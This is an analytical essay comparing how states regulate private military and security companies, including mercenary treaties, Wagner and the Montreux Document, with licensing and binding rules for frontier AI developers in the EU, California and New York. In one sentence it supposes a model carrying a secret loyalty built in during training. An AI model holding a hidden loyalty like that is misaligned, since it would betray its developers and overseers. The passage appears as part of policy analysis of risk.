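Belfield suggested in 2024 that governments could introduce licensing gradually. Developers would first notify officials of very large training runs, then submit a written argument that each run was safe, and eventually need permission before starting. They might need separate permission to release the resulting model. To detect secret training, an auditor could send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't return a solution in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The State Department had no comparable way to check on the classes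 that the military contractor MPRI taught in Croatia.

By 2025 some writers wanted private bodies to regulate AI developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a single government regulator would be a poor fit for such a fast-moving industry. Under Ball's plan, the government would license several private regulators, which would publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part.

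Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models. A developer would lose that protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully, or if its regulator withdrew certification. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignored violations.

Ball would also regulate whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will soon cover ordinary ones. This approach is sensible. Contractor licences never faced the same problem, since the service provided under a guarding contract does not become more capable between inspections.

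The weaker part of the plan is the incentive to join. A company that expects to win lawsuits over misuse has little to gain from protection against them, and the protection would not cover a developer's own accidents, such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Private regulators might also compete for developers by being lenient. Ball relies on the government to detect this and revoke the lenient regulators' licences, but officials would need much of the expertise that the plan was meant to find outside government.

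### What binds developers in December 2026

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a general licence to train or release a frontier model. Most of the binding rules make developers test their models or disclose information about them.

| Rule | Main duties | Permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models; test and secure the largest ones and report serious incidents | No |
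| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| Federal review process of June 2026 | Voluntarily show new models to officials before release | No |
| American chip export controls | Get a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries | Not for a model, but yes for exporting the chips |

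The European Union's AI Act sets the strictest rules for AI models. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

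The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Licensing authorities have a similar power, but the Commission can use it only after the model is on the market, and the developer does not need approval before release. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military purposes.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and follow what they publish. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which partly addresses the problem of a company keeping its best system to itself. But a developer that openly adopts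 weak safeguards may still comply, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies this large.

New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. When it does, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature originally passed a version that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final agreement with the governor dropped that prohibition and moved the law closer to California's. The Trump administration has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so neither state's rules are secure.

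The June 2026 federal review is voluntary. But when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, the effect was much like suspending a licence, except that the company could not look to a licensing law to find out which standard it had failed or how to appeal.

China comes closer to requiring a licence. Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must register their models, and officials first test the models' answers, largely for political content.

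Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The chip seller applies for the licence, not the AI developer, so these rules restrain foreign laboratories much more than American ones. As in the Equatorial Guinea case, the government refused permission and then reversed itself after lobbying. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, and by August officials had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications for the more powerful H200 case by case.

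Smugglers have avoided the rules by shipping restricted chips through other countries, and Chinese companies have done so by renting computing power in data centres abroad. But controls on security services face a further difficulty that chip controls don't, because guards can change their nationality or employer.

Controls on model weights are much weaker. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before most companies had to comply. The rule would not have applied to models with published weights, and export law generally does not cover published information.

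The older rules for contractors may fill a small part of this gap. An American engineer who adapts a model to control a foreign army's weapons could be providing a "defense service", as the hackers in the Emirates were. Selling the same army an ordinary AI office assistant probably would not count.

### Capture and concentration

The argument for prior approval is stronger for AI than it was for military contractors, because nobody can recall a stolen or published model and no company could pay for the worst disasters. AI developers would also find it harder to ignore a licensing authority than South African contractors did, at least while AI development depends on large data centres and scarce chips.

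The main objection to licensing is that the industry might control its regulator, which economists call capture. MPRI, a company of retired senior officers, got the State Department to reverse a license refusal in about two years. AI developers have much more money to lobby with. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring independent experts, consulting a wide range of groups and making officials wait before working for a company they regulated. These measures would help, but the government would also have to pay enough to attract experts the companies want to hire.

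Licensing could also leave fewer developers in business, since large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than new ones can. Belfield replies that the rules would apply only above a high threshold of computing power, where compliance would cost little compared with training. This is convincing for start-ups that build small models, but less so for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, or for one that publishes its weights and so cannot promise to monitor how people use them. If such companies gave up, fewer developers would control decisive capabilities.

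The government might also misuse the licence. When the Pentagon shut Anthropic out, the company kept its private customers. If the administration could also have refused permission to release a new model, it could have threatened the whole business. American arms-export law would be a bad template because it lets officials refuse a licence for almost any foreign-policy reason.

A better design would give the decision to an agency that does not buy AI. The agency would apply published safety criteria, decide by a deadline and be subject to appeal in court. Unlike Switzerland, which did not publish its first ban, it would publish its refusals and leave out only details that would help an attacker. It would also need the power to retest models after major updates and to inspect models that companies use only internally.

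## Treaties on mercenaries and the firms they miss

A licensing law covers only the firms and citizens of the country that passes it. An American licence for frontier AI would not apply to a laboratory in Shanghai. Governments usually try to close this kind of gap with a treaty, and two treaties, from 1977 and 1989, define mercenaries. Hardly anyone who works for a military company meets either definition, and the countries where most of the large companies are based never joined the 1989 treaty.

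### The six conditions of Article 47

European mercenaries fought in several African wars as colonial rule ended. In 1968 the UN General Assembly declared it a crime to use them against independence movements, but the declaration had no legal effect, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Between 1974 and 1977 governments negotiated a binding rule as part of Additional Protocol I, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Nobody at the talks defended mercenaries, but delegates worried from the start about how to define them.

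Article 47, reproduced in the ICRC's *Art. 47 of Protocol I*, denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war. A captor can therefore try a mercenary merely for having fought, which it cannot do to an ordinary soldier.

A person is a mercenary only if he meets all of six conditions. For example, a South African employed by a British company to guard American supply convoys in Iraq would have to meet all six.

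| Condition | Does the guard meet it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict | Probably not, because his contract is for guarding |
| He takes a direct part in the hostilities | Sometimes: defending a military convoy from insurgents probably counts, but driving off robbers does not |
| He fights mainly for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank earn | Hard to prove |
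| He is not a national of a party to the conflict or a resident of territory that a party controls | Yes |
| He does not belong to the armed forces of a party | Yes |
| No outside state has sent him on official duty as a member of its armed forces | Yes |

The guard is probably not a mercenary, because he fails the first condition and perhaps the third. To decide whether he meets the third, a tribunal would have to find out why he took the job and compare his pay with an American soldier's. Some companies in Iraq paid guards from poorer countries much less than American soldiers earned.

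Under the treaty definition, a mercenary cannot be a national of a party to the conflict. Global Challenges' *The Privatisation of War* (2019) points out that this condition excluded American, British, Canadian and Australian contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, since their own countries were fighting there. The Americans who fired into Nisour Square therefore could not have been mercenaries under this definition, whatever their motives.

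According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the definition also applies only in international armed conflicts, which are mainly occupations and wars between states. The ICRC stopped classifying the war in Iraq as international after the occupation formally ended in June 2004. From then on, Article 47 would not have covered the guard even if he had met all six conditions. The United States has also never ratified the protocol.

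Some of the gaps are deliberate. The fifth condition exempts the Gurkhas, whom Britain recruits from Nepal, and the French Foreign Legion. It also lets governments exempt hired fighters by giving them an official position. When Papua New Guinea hired the British company Sandline in 1997 to help defeat a rebellion, the contract provided for Sandline's men to become special constables. The historian Geoffrey Best mocked the definition in *Humanity in Warfare* (1980) for being so easy to escape.

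A better definition would still have done little about companies, because Article 47 matters only once someone has been captured and a tribunal has to decide his status. It does not make it a crime to be a mercenary, hire one or run a business that supplies them.

### The 1989 convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a stricter treaty in December 1989. Its members must not recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, must make each of these acts a crime, and must prosecute or extradite suspects. Unlike Article 47, the convention also covers foreigners recruited to overthrow a government for money, even outside armed conflict. The 2004 plot against Equatorial Guinea fits this part of the definition well, though neither Equatorial Guinea nor South Africa, where many of the plotters came from, was a member at the time.

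For armed conflicts, the convention repeats most of Article 47's definition of a mercenary, including the tests of motive, pay and nationality. It drops the requirement of direct participation, so a recruiter can be guilty before any recruit has fought, as long as prosecutors can show that the recruits meet the definition. Mercenaries themselves commit an offence only by taking part in the fighting.

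The United Nations treaty on mercenaries took almost twelve years to get the 22 members it needed to come into force, which it did in October 2001. The *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries*, the United Nations' official record of who has joined, lists 37 members. Côte d'Ivoire became the 38th in January 2025, according to a separate United Nations notice. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and South Africa have not joined. Germany, Nigeria and Angola signed in 1990 but never ratified the treaty, and Angola hired Executive Outcomes within three years of signing.

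Even some members dislike the definition. When Cuba joined in 2007, it called the pay comparison "pointless and irrelevant" because any payment should qualify. It said it would keep using the broader definition in its own criminal code.

Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, a Peruvian lawyer, investigated mercenaries for the UN for sixteen years. In his last report, in 2003, he too called the lack of a clear definition one of the greatest problems in fighting them. People could change nationality to avoid the label, and most countries had no law against mercenary work. Courts that tried mercenaries for murder had never counted their mercenary status against them, even as an aggravating circumstance. Bernales Ballesteros proposed a definition that would cover fighters employed by companies, and wanted states punished for using mercenaries in covert interventions.

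Governments did not adopt it. The same tests have since reappeared in plans for an African criminal court. *Crime of mercenarism*, a chapter on those plans, questions whether the tests suit the commercial companies now working on the continent.

The treaties may have had some indirect effect. Western companies took great care to describe themselves as guards and trainers, and few openly sold combat after Executive Outcomes closed. The stigma attached to mercenaries probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because wealthy clients mostly wanted guards and trainers anyway.

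### A company that officially did not exist

Russia's Wagner Group did sell combat. It appeared in 2014, when its men fought alongside pro-Russian forces in eastern Ukraine. Its field commander, Dmitry Utkin, was a former officer of Russian military intelligence. The man behind it, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich from government catering contracts. He denied any connection with Wagner until September 2022 and sued people who reported one.

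Russian law prohibits private military companies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) notes this in a text that accuses Wagner and a similar group, Redut, of torturing and executing Ukrainian prisoners and civilians. The Russian government used Wagner despite the ban. Because of the ban, no company was registered under that name for a regulator to license or a victim to sue, and Moscow could deny responsibility for what the fighters did. The ban probably also gave the government power over the fighters, because prosecutors could charge any of them whenever it was convenient.

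Wagner also worked in Syria, Libya, Sudan, Mozambique, the Central African Republic and Mali. African governments hired it to fight rebels, and companies linked to Prigozhin obtained gold and diamond concessions. *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (Mosidze, 2025) reports that Wagner took part in 298 violent events in Mali between December 2021 and June 2023. According to UN investigators, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters, whom witnesses described as Russians, killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022.

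In the Central African Republic, Wagner also used weapons that other countries had supplied to the national army, although the government had signed certificates promising that nobody else would have them. An AI developer that sells access to an approved customer runs much the same risk, since the customer may let someone else use the account.

A Russian who fights for Wagner in Ukraine is not a mercenary under either treaty, because Russia is a party to that war. Article 47 did not apply in Mali, because the war there was between a government and rebels. But the 1989 convention is not limited to wars between states, and Wagner's men in Mali may be among the few company employees who met its definition. They were foreigners who fought for money, they probably earned far more than Malian soldiers, and Russia denied having sent them. Mali joined the convention in 2002, so it should have kept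 them out or prosecuted them, but it was their client and called them instructors.

### The mutiny and Africa Corps

By early 2023 Wagner had perhaps 50,000 men in Ukraine, most of them recruited from prisons. Prigozhin spent months accusing the defence ministry of withholding ammunition. On 10 June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused the order, which would have ended his control of his army.

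On 23 June Prigozhin sent his fighters from Ukraine into Russia. They occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance. A column then drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. He turned it back the next day, after President Lukashenko of Belarus arranged a deal under which Russia would drop the charges against Prigozhin. Prigozhin and Utkin died in a plane crash two months later.

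Three days after the mutiny, President Putin said that the state had fully funded Wagner, including more than 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in wages and bonuses over the previous year. He had reason to exaggerate, since he wanted Prigozhin to look ungrateful. Wagner also had its own income in Africa, but its army in Ukraine clearly could not have lasted long without Russian money, fuel and shells.

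The mutiny is good evidence that a state can break up a firm that depends on it, since Russia took over Wagner's heavy weapons and many of its fighters within weeks. The evidence that dependence keeps a firm obedient is much weaker. Wagner depended on the state throughout its quarrel with the ministry, and it still rebelled when it was about to lose its autonomy. The government had also put up with Prigozhin's insults for months because it needed his men to capture Bakhmut.

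A government planning to take over an AI laboratory might therefore be most at risk between the announcement and the takeover. The staff would be unarmed, but they could resign, move abroad or copy the model, and they would have other sources of money. Russia's success against a firm that it supplied with ammunition is weak evidence of how a government would fare against a developer with its own revenue and a finished model.

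Prigozhin's fate doesn't show the rule of law at work either. Russia had a criminal ban on mercenaries and could easily have tried him for armed revolt, but it dropped the case, and Western officials widely suspected that the plane crash that killed him was an assassination.

In late 2023 Russia's defence ministry began moving Wagner's African operations into a new force called Africa Corps. Wagner announced its departure from Mali in June 2025, but Africa Corps stayed. In the Central African Republic, fighters continued to use the Wagner name long after its founder's death.

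The change made Russia more clearly responsible in law, because a state is legally responsible for the conduct of its own armed forces. It also moved the fighters further from the definition of a mercenary. A man who fought for Wagner in Mali in 2022 may have met that definition, but he would not meet it if he did the same job in 2026 as a member of Russia's armed forces on official duty.

### Chinese security companies

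A few dozen Chinese security companies work abroad, mostly protecting Chinese mines, ports and construction sites, and they have little in common with Wagner. Former soldiers and police officers run many of them. Chinese gun laws are strict, so their staff usually go unarmed and rely on local guards or police when they need weapons. Neither mercenary treaty covers this work, because nobody has hired these guards to fight.

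Many of the companies have close links to the state, and Chinese rules require majority state ownership for any company that provides armed escorts within China. A definition of contractors that covers only purely private businesses could therefore miss some of them.

### The United Nations draft

The UN has been working on rules for private military companies for more than fifteen years. In 2010 a panel of independent experts on mercenaries sent the UN Human Rights Council a draft convention and asked it to set up a group of governments to work on a treaty. The council set up the group, with Russia and China voting for it and the United States, Britain and France voting against, but the group produced no treaty.

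In 2017 the UN Human Rights Council created a second group, which has been meeting since 2019. Its mandate, quoted in the Council's report on the third session (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), is to work out a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof". This wording left open whether the framework would be a treaty, because governments could not agree whether they wanted one. According to a United Nations report, the chairman accepted at the fourth session that this was still unsettled, but said that the existing voluntary rules were inadequate. The best known of these rules are in the Montreux Document.

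Governments discussed a fourth draft in April 2025. The draft would cover companies owned wholly or partly by a state, which the Montreux Document does not (Tóth, 2025, *Current international efforts to regulate private military and security companies*). It would also require states to pass laws on contractors and punish international crimes.

Leaving payment out of the definition looks like an advantage after Article 47, which requires proof of motive. Payment is easier to prove than motive, but a state-owned company may not need a profit, and a company used for deniable operations can hide who pays it. Tóth still regrets the omission, because profit is the main reason these companies exist.

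The draft also defines a victim only as someone harmed by an international crime. The strike on the school in Minab may have been an honest mistake, and if it was, the families of those killed would probably not qualify.

### Work that only officials may do

The fourth draft's ban on hiring companies for combat, detention and interrogation allows no exceptions. An earlier version called such activities "State functions", but some governments objected that nobody agreed on what a state's functions were. The negotiators switched to "Prohibited Activities", a term that only requires governments to agree on which activities to ban.

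American law similarly reserves "inherently governmental functions", tasks so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may perform them. The principle is decades old, and the Pentagon accepted that it covered combat. The Pentagon still hired guards with machine guns, because it classified their work as defensive, and it hired CACI's interrogators. In 2009 Congress banned contractors from interrogating military detainees, though the defence secretary can waive the ban. A short list of named tasks is easier to enforce than a general principle, and a company cannot avoid such a list by changing its nationality or legal form.

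AI could make even a good list less effective. Suppose a treaty bans companies from choosing targets. A company's model recommends a building, and an officer approves the strike after a few seconds. Legally, the officer has chosen the target and the company has only supplied software. The ban would have to include a test of whether the officer had enough time and information to disagree. It might, for example, require a record of how long each review took and how often officers rejected a recommendation.

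The list would cover a company more clearly if its own staff ran the system during an operation, but the company can easily avoid this by training soldiers to run it.

### The fifth draft and the governments' positions

Governments discussed a revised fifth draft at the group's seventh session, from 27 to 30 April 2026. Its article on weapons, which Mosidze analysed in the original fifth draft, would require states to control how companies buy, move and store weapons, including on ships used as floating armouries. States would also have to prevent companies from using weapons that international law prohibits.

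The draft lists examples of prohibited weapons, including cyber weapons, in square brackets, which usually means negotiators have not agreed on the wording. A number of delegations want to delete the whole list. Even if it survives, an ordinary frontier model would probably fall outside the prohibition, because no treaty bans such models. Mosidze would also require companies to keep records of everything they do with weapons.

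In its *EU Statement*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) told the UN's mercenary experts that their work would be more effective if they stopped conflating mercenaries with private military companies. The EU has imposed sanctions on people and groups involved in mercenary activities, and it singles out Wagner as a destabilising force.

Critics of the industry reject this distinction. TNI's *Blurring the monopoly on violence* calls military companies "essentially a new kind of mercenary", while accepting that they differ from mercenaries as international law defines them.

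Russia voted for negotiations in 2010, although it had not joined the 1989 convention, and in 2014 it was using Wagner. Its vote shows that a government may risk little by supporting negotiations. The United States opposed the process from the start and stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in 2025. Tóth suspects that many states are comfortable without binding rules because contractors let them fight more cheaply and avoid some of the blame. The record of these negotiations is consistent with that suspicion.

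### Do AI suppliers count?

Privacy International argues in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* that firms providing surveillance services for military or security purposes are already PMSCs. It notes that such services were a minor part of the industry when the Council created the negotiating group in 2017. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the 2026 session that surveillance and data processing had become central to the industry. Privacy International wants the draft to protect privacy throughout and to add rules on surveillance technology modelled on the existing ones for weapons.

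The UN's mercenary experts have moved in the same direction. In 2020 they broadened their work from mercenaries in the strict sense to "mercenary-related actors", according to a United Nations report. A year later they published a study of "cybermercenaries", which the CyberPeace Institute summarised.

According to ABC Color's *Expertos alertan sobre el creciente uso de tecnologías como la IA* (2026), experts who reported to the Human Rights Council on technology in September 2026 warned that mercenaries and private military groups increasingly use AI, drones and surveillance tools, and that this threatens human rights. The warning is about contractors that use AI, and does not settle whether the company that made the AI is also a contractor.

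Their request for evidence, published by Small Wars Journal, had gone further by listing AI among the tools that armed forces and intelligence services now rely on, along with cloud hosting, commercial satellites and data brokers. It also said that the line between military and civilian technology had blurred. Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto that investigates spyware, warned in its *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026) that when states rely on companies for digital operations, compliance with human rights law becomes harder to ensure.

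Privacy International's argument holds for a company that runs a surveillance operation for an army. Such a company provides a security service in any normal sense, and it may do more harm than a firm that supplies gate guards. The argument is weaker for a company that sells the same AI model to armies, schools and accountants. If every technology supplier to an army counted as a PMSC, the category would include phone companies and makers of office software, and rules designed for armed guards would make little sense for most of them.

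Classifying the service would be more practical. Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA could count as providing a military or intelligence service, while its ordinary chatbot would not. A developer that adapted a model for targeting would have duties for that work, such as keeping records and checking for human rights risks. But whatever definition governments choose, contractor law has no obvious place for risks that come from the general model, such as its theft or a secret loyalty built in during training.

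### Thresholds that are harder to escape

Rules for frontier AI mostly avoid the mistake in Article 47. The EU bases its threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, which a regulator can estimate from chips and electricity without asking why the company built the model, who owns the company or what it calls itself.

California's law is more likely to miss powerful developers, because its main duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as its computing power. A developer funded by a hedge fund, as the Chinese company DeepSeek was, or by a government might train a very powerful model with little revenue. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies, but it can also exempt rich ones that do not need customers.

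Compute thresholds have weaknesses of their own. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models that matter. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or improve a model by letting it work longer on each question. They may do these things for ordinary commercial reasons and end up below the threshold by accident.

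A capability threshold deals with this by relying on tests of what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. An outsider can repeat such a test, which nobody could do with a guard's motive. But somebody has to test the model before it causes harm, and testers may not discover everything it can do. It is probably most sensible to use a computing-power threshold to decide which models need testing, and to lower it as algorithms improve. Officials would also need the authority to test a model below that threshold if they had reason to think it dangerous.

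### Developers outside the rules

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a threshold would not apply to a developer whose government rejected it. The 1989 convention attracted few of the states whose companies it was supposed to restrain. An AI treaty that either the United States or China did not join would have the same defect. Other governments could also host developers that wanted to avoid the treaty, or use a nominally private laboratory as Russia used Wagner.

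DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies make this harder by releasing the weights of strong models, which anyone can download and modify. A user in Brazil or Belgium could remove the safeguards without the developer knowing.

Wagner needed a government to invite it. If Mali had obeyed the 1989 convention, Wagner could not have fought there as it did, even though Russia had never joined. But people can download an AI model without any government's permission. Countries that joined an AI treaty could forbid their cloud companies to host a dangerous model and punish people who misused it, but they could not remove the copies already on private computers.

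The United States and its allies have a form of control that the members of the mercenary convention lacked. They dominate the supply of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and can refuse both to a country that stays out of a treaty. Chinese laboratories have still trained strong models under American export controls, using older chips, smuggled chips and efficient methods, and China is building its own chip industry.

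Chip controls are therefore more likely to delay a rival than to stop it, and a shared threat may be a better reason for China to join. The Chinese government has as much to fear as any other from a stolen or published model that can attack its networks. By contrast, the states that hired or tolerated Wagner mostly expected others to suffer the consequences.

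## The Montreux Document and other non-binding rules for states

Most of the states that hire military companies or are home to them did not join the United Nations treaty on mercenaries. In 2006 Switzerland and the ICRC began negotiating a non-binding text, the Montreux Document, of the kind lawyers call "soft law". Seventeen governments agreed on it in less than three years, including those of the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan. Governments have since used the same method for commercial hacking tools and military AI.

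### What the Montreux Document contains

The Montreux Document of 17 September 2008 has two parts. Part One sets out in 27 statements what international law already requires. Part Two lists 73 good practices, which governments may adopt or ignore. Both parts are organised mainly by the three state roles (contracting, territorial and home), so a government can look up what applies to it.

| State | An existing duty (Part One) | A good practice (Part Two) |
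|---|---|---|
| Contracting | Not to hire a company to do the job of the officer responsible for a prisoner-of-war camp | Choose companies on more than the lowest price |
| Territorial | To investigate people suspected of international crimes such as torture, and prosecute or extradite them where the law requires it | Limit the weapons a company may import, and register their serial numbers |
| Home | To do what it can to prevent and punish violations of the laws of war by its companies | Have the officials who license a company work closely with the country's representatives abroad |

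The *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* (2015) explains that each statement rewords a general rule to make clear how it applies to contractors. For example, the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 puts every prisoner-of-war camp under an officer of the regular armed forces, so a state cannot give that officer's job to a company, even though the convention does not mention companies. According to the ICRC, a state may still hire a company for some of the camp's administrative work.

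The statement on when a state is responsible for a contractor's conduct is harder to apply. A state is responsible if the contractors belong to its armed forces, if the law gives them governmental authority, or if they act on the state's instructions or under its effective control. Hiring the company is not enough on its own. A responsible state must provide reparation for any violations. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the United States was responsible for the shooting in Nisour Square. Blackwater's guards were protecting diplomats under a State Department contract, but their team leader had taken them there against orders.

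Military contractors have few direct duties under international law. The laws of war bind the parties to a conflict and individuals, so a company must follow them only where national law requires it. A company's managers can be criminally liable for failing to control staff who commit war crimes. According to the ICRC, a civilian manager is liable only if they knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information about it.

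### Why seventeen governments agreed

Switzerland and the ICRC expected a treaty to take many years to negotiate, because governments disagreed so strongly about the industry. They also limited the talks to a small group of governments. Peter Maurer, then a Swiss ambassador, explained why at a public discussion in New York, transcribed in the International Peace Institute's *Beyond Market Forces* (2009). A few countries hired most of the contractors and a few others had them on their territory, so the organisers started with those countries. They consulted companies and campaign groups too. Maurer admitted that one or two governments had withdrawn or become sceptical near the end.

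The final meeting took place a year after the Nisour Square shooting, when everyone involved had seen how easily it could become unclear who was responsible. Maurer wanted the three state roles to end the "blame game", in which the client blamed the company, somebody else blamed the client, and a third government said it could do nothing.

Governments risked little by agreeing to the Montreux Document. Its preface states that it creates no new obligations and does not endorse the use of contractors. No state has to adopt any particular good practice. The United States could therefore keep hiring contractors, and other governments could still ban them.

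A government can join the Montreux Document by sending a letter of support. DCAF, the Geneva research centre that handles the paperwork, publishes a template with a blank for the government's name. The government does not have to show that it has changed any law or contract.

The number of states supporting the Montreux Document had risen from 17 to 31 by July 2009 and reached 59 by 2023. The Swiss foreign ministry now counts 61, along with the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The mercenary convention has fewer than 40 members after more than 35 years. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has joined the convention, but all except Russia support the Montreux Document.

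Support for the Montreux Document is weakest where contractors have recently done some of the most harm. In June 2020, DCAF listed 56 participating states, only five of them African. Mali, the Central African Republic, Sudan and Mozambique, where Wagner worked, were not on the list.

### How it is supposed to work

A voluntary text can still influence a government by settling what the law means. The Stimson Center argues that by endorsing the Montreux Document, a state publicly confirms that it understands its existing duties as the document describes them. An American or Chinese official would then find it awkward to claim that no law applies to contractors, since other governments could quote the text in reply. This is useful in diplomacy but gives no one a new right to sue.

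Legislators can also use the Montreux Document as a model. Switzerland's law on private security companies draws heavily on its good practices, according to *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, an interview with two officials that the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs published fifteen years after the agreement. The officials said that 46 participating states now had a specific law on these companies. That number does not show how many of the laws resulted from the document. South Africa, for example, had passed its own ten years before the agreement.

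Switzerland's experience suggests that a model law is most useful once politicians already want one. The Swiss government had led the negotiations on the Montreux Document, but still had no federal rules for companies working in war zones when the British contractor Aegis moved to Basel in 2010. One official said the debate over Aegis had given "additional impetus" to the Swiss law. Britain also helped write the document, which recommends that home states consider licensing, but Britain still does not license most security services.

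The Montreux Document Forum was supposed to create peer pressure among governments. It held its founding meeting in Geneva in December 2014, according to the ICRC. Governments used it to compare their laws and discuss problems, and a separate working group dealt with security at sea. The Stimson Center reports that the Forum held annual plenary meetings until 2021 but had not met in person again by September 2024. New states kept joining, including Slovakia in 2022 and Romania in 2023.

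The Forum has also set up a network for the officials who supervise security companies. This may be more useful than a full meeting of diplomats, because a Swiss licensing official can ask a foreign colleague about a company that has applied to both. But it puts little pressure on a government that has done nothing since it sent its letter. The Montreux Document does not require progress reports, and no outside body checks whether participants follow it. The Stimson Center and the Swiss officials cite one study, though, that links putting the text into national law with less violence against civilians.

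### Three criticisms

Amnesty International (2008) took part in the consultations and thought the good practices would bring "real progress" if states adopted them. Its main complaint was that Part One described the existing law too weakly. Under human rights law, states have a duty of due diligence, meaning a reasonable effort to prevent, investigate and punish abuses by private parties. The 27 statements never use the term, and they require states to take appropriate measures only "in specific circumstances", which they do not define.

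The ICRC does use the term "due diligence" in the explanatory notes it published with the text, and Maurer described the statements as covering it. But the governments had agreed only on the statements. Amnesty also doubted that a state at war could negotiate over who would try contractors, or run courts able to try them. Iraq had this problem. The good practices recommend that home states help territorial states supervise companies, though no state has to.

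Others object that the text gives victims no remedy. *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law* (Orlando, 2025), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, concludes that only a binding instrument could guide states adequately. The good practices do recommend that states provide for civil liability and check that companies can afford to pay for harm they cause. The United States helped to write them, but in August 2026 a US appeals court threw out the $42 million verdict that three former Abu Ghraib detainees had won against CACI.

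Defenders of the Montreux Document can reply that no binding alternative was available. In 2009 the same assembly called for a European instrument on contractors. The following year a committee of government lawyers advised against treaty negotiations at that time, and the Council's member governments drafted nothing. Orlando regrets that they also did not endorse the Montreux Document on the Council's behalf. Negotiations at the United Nations have not produced a treaty either. The Montreux Document therefore probably did not take the place of a stronger agreement, though it may have made some governments feel less need for one.

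The third criticism is that the Montreux Document made the industry respectable. Two of the industry's trade associations supported it almost immediately, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*, so they presumably expected to benefit. Maurer acknowledged the "fine line" between reducing the harm done by a business and legitimising it. The ICRC answers that the laws of war apply to every armed group whether or not anybody approves of it, and that explaining those laws to contractors likewise implies no approval. This argument is convincing for the document's legal statements but less so for its 73 good practices, which describe how to buy security services responsibly and so make buying them look normal.

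The Swiss officials were also asked whether Wagner had made the Montreux Document irrelevant. They replied that most security companies are small local businesses, which good regulation can make useful. That is a fair defence of the document's value in ordinary cases, but a voluntary standard has little effect on a government that uses a company to hide its own role.

### Hacking tools

The Stimson Center has proposed a code of conduct and outside monitoring for cyberspace, which would extend the Montreux method to a field where governments often rely on private hackers and deny any connection with them. UN members have already agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behavior there, which include helping each other after serious attacks, protecting the software supply chain and leaving other countries' emergency response teams alone. The Stimson Center also wants a central platform,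 supervised by governments, companies and campaign groups, where states could share information about incidents.

However, the Montreux Document restated binding treaties, whereas the eleven norms are voluntary. A company or state that ignored the new arrangement, which is based on those norms, would often break no binding law. International law applies to cyber operations, but governments disagree about some of its basic rules, such as when hacking a foreign network violates a country's sovereignty.

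Britain and France have gone further with the Pall Mall Process, which they started in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. In April 2025 a conference in Paris produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than twenty governments supported at first. The code's four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Governments that support it should control exports of hacking tools, use their buying power to reward responsible sellers, and put their own use of the tools under independent supervision.

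The Pall Mall code has much in common with Part Two of the Montreux Document, including the idea that a government should be careful about whom it buys from. The code has less existing law to build on, because no treaty comprehensively regulates spying in peacetime. Israel, an important home state where NSO Group developed the Pegasus spyware, was also not among the code's first supporters.

### Military AI

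Governments have produced several non-binding texts on military AI since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) describes how experts and companies held sessions alongside the governments, which issued a "Call to Action". A second summit in Seoul in September 2024 produced a "Blueprint for Action".

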